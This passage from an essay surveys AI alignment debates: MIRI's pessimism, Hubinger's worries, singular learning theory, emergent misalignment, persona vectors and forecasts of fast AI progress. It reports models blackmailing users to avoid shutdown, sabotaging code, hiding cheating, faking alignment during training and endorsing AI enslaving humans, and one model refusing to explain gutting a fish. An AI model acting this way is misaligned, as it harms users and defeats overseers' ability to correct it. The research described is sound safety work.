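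Carlsmith complains in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that pessimists learn from the bad cases but not from the good ones. Suppose the chance of bad behaviour in an unusual situation is 30 per cent if a theory of alien drives is right, and 10 per cent if a more hopeful theory is right. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 3, and each success multiplies them by 70/90, or about 0.78. Two failures and eight successes raise the odds by a factor of only 1.2, but someone who hears about only the two failures would multiply them by 9.

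Carlsmith adds that when current models misbehave, they mostly seem to be after something recognizable, such as finishing the task, being helpful or staying in operation. He has yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal. He accepts that AIs' motives may well be alien, but denies that this makes them deadly. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes. Similarly, an AI could check whether each action follows the instructions, and refuse if it doesn't, without having any human-like reason for doing so. It would only need to turn down the dangerous options it actually meets, rather than have values good enough to run the world.

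This is a serious objection to the step from "alien" to "lethal", but Carlsmith concedes two points that help MIRI's case. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, which will give those AIs a reason to break any rule that gets in the way. Alien motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will act in a new situation.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He worries about later models because he thinks the hard parts of the problem have not yet arisen. People can still check what current models are doing, and the models that have gone wrong were easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

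Hubinger worries most about training AIs on long projects in the real world, such as running a company. In early 2024, he gave this a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Such projects reward an AI for gathering resources and influence, and they may give it a lasting goal of its own, which it protects by behaving well in training. From then on, its scores no longer depend on what the goal is, so training stops correcting the goal, which can then drift anywhere. This gives Soares's free parameter a specific mechanism that researchers can study. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replies that today's AIs are relevant to the hard parts, because they show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimization. This is a fair point against item 22 if it also holds for AIs trained on long projects, a kind of training that Hubinger said in 2025 had barely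 begun.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from trying to shape a model's values with documents during midtraining, an intermediate stage of training. The documents had a clear effect on tests close to the training data, and the effect faded on tests further away. In realistic chats and agent tasks, a model trained on "aligned" documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned ones. This fits MIRI's expectation that alignment training can be shallow. But the effect of the misaligned documents faded too, and the experiment did not compare either effect with how far a skill generalizes, so it doesn't establish that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

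More capable models still show such failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. The researchers' examples from a year earlier included models that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Helping with fraud and coaching whistleblowers are hard to explain by a single hidden goal, so the new cases aren't clear evidence of alien drives rather than poor judgement. The researchers could also recognize all four kinds of misconduct, so these are among the failures that Hubinger considers easy.

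## Whether the science can arrive before dangerous AI

If people can recognize an AI's failures, they can study them and perhaps build a science of training in time. Yudkowsky argues that they won't. He starts from item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, the "first critical try", which is the first attempt at aligning an AI so capable that failure would kill everyone. Before that attempt, people can gather all sorts of information from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of a second attempt. With unlimited retries, he writes, people would work out within a hundred years which bright ideas succeed.

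Yudkowsky also thinks the science has a deadline. He predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so the leader can't solve the problem just by holding back.

### What safe AIs can teach

Item 10 applies the same reasoning to training. Developers can't align a lethal AI by running it and penalizing it if it kills or deceives its operators. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and rely on its alignment lasting once it is stronger. Researchers testing a theory of training face the same limit, because they can check its predictions only against AIs that are safe to run.

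This rules out trial and error on dangerous AIs, but not a theory of training. In the exit program, researchers can confirm that *a* − *b* stays constant by reading the weights in ordinary buildings, without sending anyone into the one with the cupboard. The limit matters if strong AIs differ from weak ones in ways the theory leaves out, and according to items 13 and 14, they will.

Item 13 is about alignment problems that appear late. Yudkowsky's example is deception, where an AI changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He suggests that if we know nothing else, we might guess that deception is about the median problem in order of appearance, in which case around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after it.

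The guess is very loose. If deception is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, the average share of problems still to come is a half, but there is only an even chance that the true share lies between a quarter and three quarters. The guess also assumes that deception is a typical problem, but Yudkowsky picked it himself, and the problems people can foresee may tend to be early ones. Deception has already appeared in fairly weak models, such as the Claude model that apologized for cheating and then hid it better. Even if half of the problems were still to come when deception appeared, we wouldn't know how many of them would show up before the first critical try, while researchers can still study them safely.

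Researchers can also cause a problem in the laboratory before it would otherwise appear. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, provided they foresee all the lethal problems, manage to produce them, and find solutions that still work when the real ones arrive.

Item 14 describes a problem that may be impossible to produce safely. An AI has a real option to kill and replace its programmers only once it can expect to succeed. Developers could stage a toy version and train the AI to refuse, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce a patch that breaks in a superintelligence. A theory based only on observed choices would help little, because no AI that is safe to study has faced this choice. The theory would have to identify what the AI wants and predict its choice from that.

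### Soares's survey of the field

In 2022, Soares assessed whether each research programme he knew of would help an AI's alignment survive the sharp left turn. He counted nine or more that assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, and about two that might make things slightly safer. Four or five addressed part of the problem, and MIRI supported about three of those.

One plan that failed Soares's test was to train AIs to be truthful. He replied that nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is a much harder concept than diamond. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on truthful AI, answered that the project had never tried to solve the hard part of alignment. Hubinger's idea was closer to a theory of training. He hoped to find a training method that produces capable, aligned AIs and publish it so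 that everyone would use it. Soares thought Hubinger was assuming a solution to the hard problem and adding further steps.

Soares thought more highly of John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions". Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognize the concepts of even a very alien mind. Soares doubted this but considered it a real attempt to solve the problem. He also supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, though he thought it would solve the problem only if it succeeded wildly. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans he judged.

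Soares thought that, at the pace of the previous decade, the conceptual work MIRI supported would take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He allowed that early breakthroughs might lead to others, or that fifty people might succeed where three to six had not, but he forecast "death by problem not assailed".

Apart from technical understanding of intelligence, the only thing Soares named that could change his mind in time was seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He didn't say what the thresholds were and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them, so it is hard to say whether anything AIs have done since 2022 should count.

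MIRI acted on this pessimism. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, when Soares judged that the programme it started in 2017 had "largely failed". In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, far too soon to complete a century of work. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made an international halt to AI development the main objective, ahead of research. By the end of 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

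Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed and thought that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. A commenter on the strategy update also disagreed, arguing that conceptual progress often looks impossible until it suddenly happens, as it did for Newton, Darwin and Einstein. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. This is a good reason to distrust the century estimate, which extrapolates from the work of very few people, though a breakthrough could still come too late.

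### What the mathematics of training can predict

Developers can already forecast loss well, because it falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as a model and its computing budget grow. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that these laws are precise but that nobody can explain the mechanism behind them. It also finds no concise theory that connects the small updates of training to their large-scale results, and warns that without one, people are building AGI by trial and error. The institute, which wants to fund this research, therefore largely agrees with MIRI about the present state of the science.

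Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, comes closest to a calculation of the prior odds that the robot example simply assumed. It compares regions of weights, each of which contains many similar solutions. Its main approximation is

F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss per example for the best solution in the region. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex that solution is, meaning how precisely the weights must be set. Halving the extra loss allowed shrinks the volume of acceptable weights by a factor of about 2 to the power λ. A simple solution has a low λ because many nearby settings work almost as well. F is the free energy, and regions with a lower F are more probable after learning. The logarithm is natural, so F is measured in nats, and each nat of difference between two regions multiplies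 the odds in favor of the one with the lower F by about 2.7.

Suppose two solutions have the same loss on a million examples, but λ is 5 higher for one of them. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the simpler solution, which has the lower λ, has an advantage of 5 × 13.8, or about 69 nats. That makes it 10³⁰ times as probable as the other.

A small difference in loss can reverse this. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.0001 nats per example, its advantage over 100,000 examples is 10 nats, which is less than its complexity penalty of about 58 nats. Over a million examples, the advantage grows to 100 nats, while the penalty rises only to 69. The theory therefore predicts that the favoured solution will switch at about 670,000 examples. Such a switch could look like a sudden change in what a network has learned, even though the underlying formula is smooth.

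But the formula cannot distinguish the exit-seeking program from the one that seeks green signs. Both have zero loss, and the loss rises equally steeply around each, so λ is ½ for both and F is the same.

Two goals in a large network might well differ in λ, and the formula would then strongly favour one of them. But to use it, somebody would have to know which weights correspond to wanting a clean room and which to wanting a high counter. Researchers estimate λ around solutions that training has already found, and it measures their complexity, not what the network wants. The formula also describes an idealized Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent may stop in a less probable region because of where it started. UK AISI lists as an open question whether measurements of λ can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change.

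### A result the experts did not foresee

A more direct test of the science is whether researchers can predict how a known change in training will alter a model's character. They failed such a test in early 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, or training the finished model a little further, on 6,000 coding requests. Each request came with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

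The model also gave unpleasant answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and some of its answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

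Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when a user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. In another experiment, a model instructed to be evil generated number sequences, which often included 666 and 911. Training on the numbers alone also produced some misalignment.

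The size of the effect is disputed. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up work, objects that the high rates depend on hand-picked questions or on answers in a code-like format. The reader notes that the open model Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. But other researchers have since found rates of up to 40 per cent after training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, so the effect doesn't depend on insecure code.

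Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to rate a long list of possible outcomes. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that these researchers found the actual results highly surprising. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* collects Evans's remarks and other reactions, including Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky wrote, "I wouldn't have called this outcome," and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it as a sign that good things, even secure code, had become tangled together in one central preference. He thought this might let people get more useful work out of AIs before the AIs turn on them, but he didn't think it changed how things would end.

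Yudkowsky and Soares are less enthusiastic. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the result a minor positive update. They doubt that the model's idea of goodness matches actual goodness, and mention a model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this unethical.

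The failed forecast supports MIRI's view that nobody can yet predict what training will do to a model's character. The result itself is less helpful to MIRI's case. The training data left open how the model would behave outside coding, and the model learned a crude but very recognizable kind of villainy. Researchers can use regularities like this one to make forecasts.

Some researchers already forecast how training will change a model's traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors". They have a model give answers that show a trait, such as malice, and answers that don't, and average the network's internal activity over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the trait. Before training on a dataset, they measure how far its answers lie along this direction compared with the answers the model would have given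 itself. If the data lie much further towards malice, they forecast that training on the data will make the model more malicious.

This is a real prediction about character, but it covers only traits that somebody has thought to look for, and it starts from an existing model instead of predicting one from scratch. It also doesn't show what a trait would lead to in a far more capable AI. And it isn't always obvious what data will teach a model. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Evans, describes an experiment in which a model that liked owls produced seemingly meaningless numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, which a person reading them would have had no reason to expect. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model.

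### The pace of AI and the pace of theory

Persona vectors suggest that the science is advancing, but AI is advancing fast too. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AIs, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

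Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AIs will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the forecaster among them with the shortest timeline had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report was their biggest reason for the change, so the forecast does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

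If these forecasts are roughly right, people have very little time to develop the theory without AI's help. The century of work Soares had in mind would take fifty years at twice the speed, and finishing it in two years would require a fifty-fold speed-up. A coarse theory might need much less work than a full understanding of minds. Still, the main hope has to be that AIs will do most of the work.

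Christiano, a critic of *AGI Ruin*, now hopes, with little confidence, that AIs will find out how to keep a superintelligence under control while they are rapidly improving. In a concession on timing, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He thinks better grading of AIs' work should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

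AIs now prove major theorems, so the hope that they could help develop a theory of training in time is less far-fetched than it was in 2022. Such a theory would contain a lot of mathematics, and a computer can check a proof whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it. People could also test the theory's predictions on small networks. But a correct proof doesn't show that its assumptions hold for a real AI, or that its definition of a goal captures what matters. People would still have to judge both, and a misaligned AI might have reason to mislead them.

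Yudkowsky's objections in *AGI Ruin* apply to that judgement. In items 28 to 31, he argues that people can't foresee all the consequences of a smarter AI's output, and that such an AI can choose its output to deceive them. He concludes that no AGI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check first. Soares raises a related problem with using AIs to decode other AIs. A decoder able to understand an alien mind may itself need the kind of capability that arrives with the sharp left turn, and people would then have to keep the decoder honest too. He and Yudkowsky would rather people enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter humans.

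These objections are strongest against an AI that is much smarter than its checkers. They are weaker against AIs that are good at mathematics but can't yet reliably deceive experts or survive a conflict with them. In his reaction to emergent misalignment, Yudkowsky conceded that such AIs may be more useful than he had expected, though the uses he named were biotechnology and perhaps intelligence augmentation. AI-built theory could therefore arrive in time if AIs become able to develop it long before they become too dangerous to trust. The forecasts for 2027 suggest the time between the two may be short. The same AIs also speed up capabilities research. Benchmarks quickly show whether an idea in that field works, but there is no comparable test for a theory of what AIs will want in new conditions.
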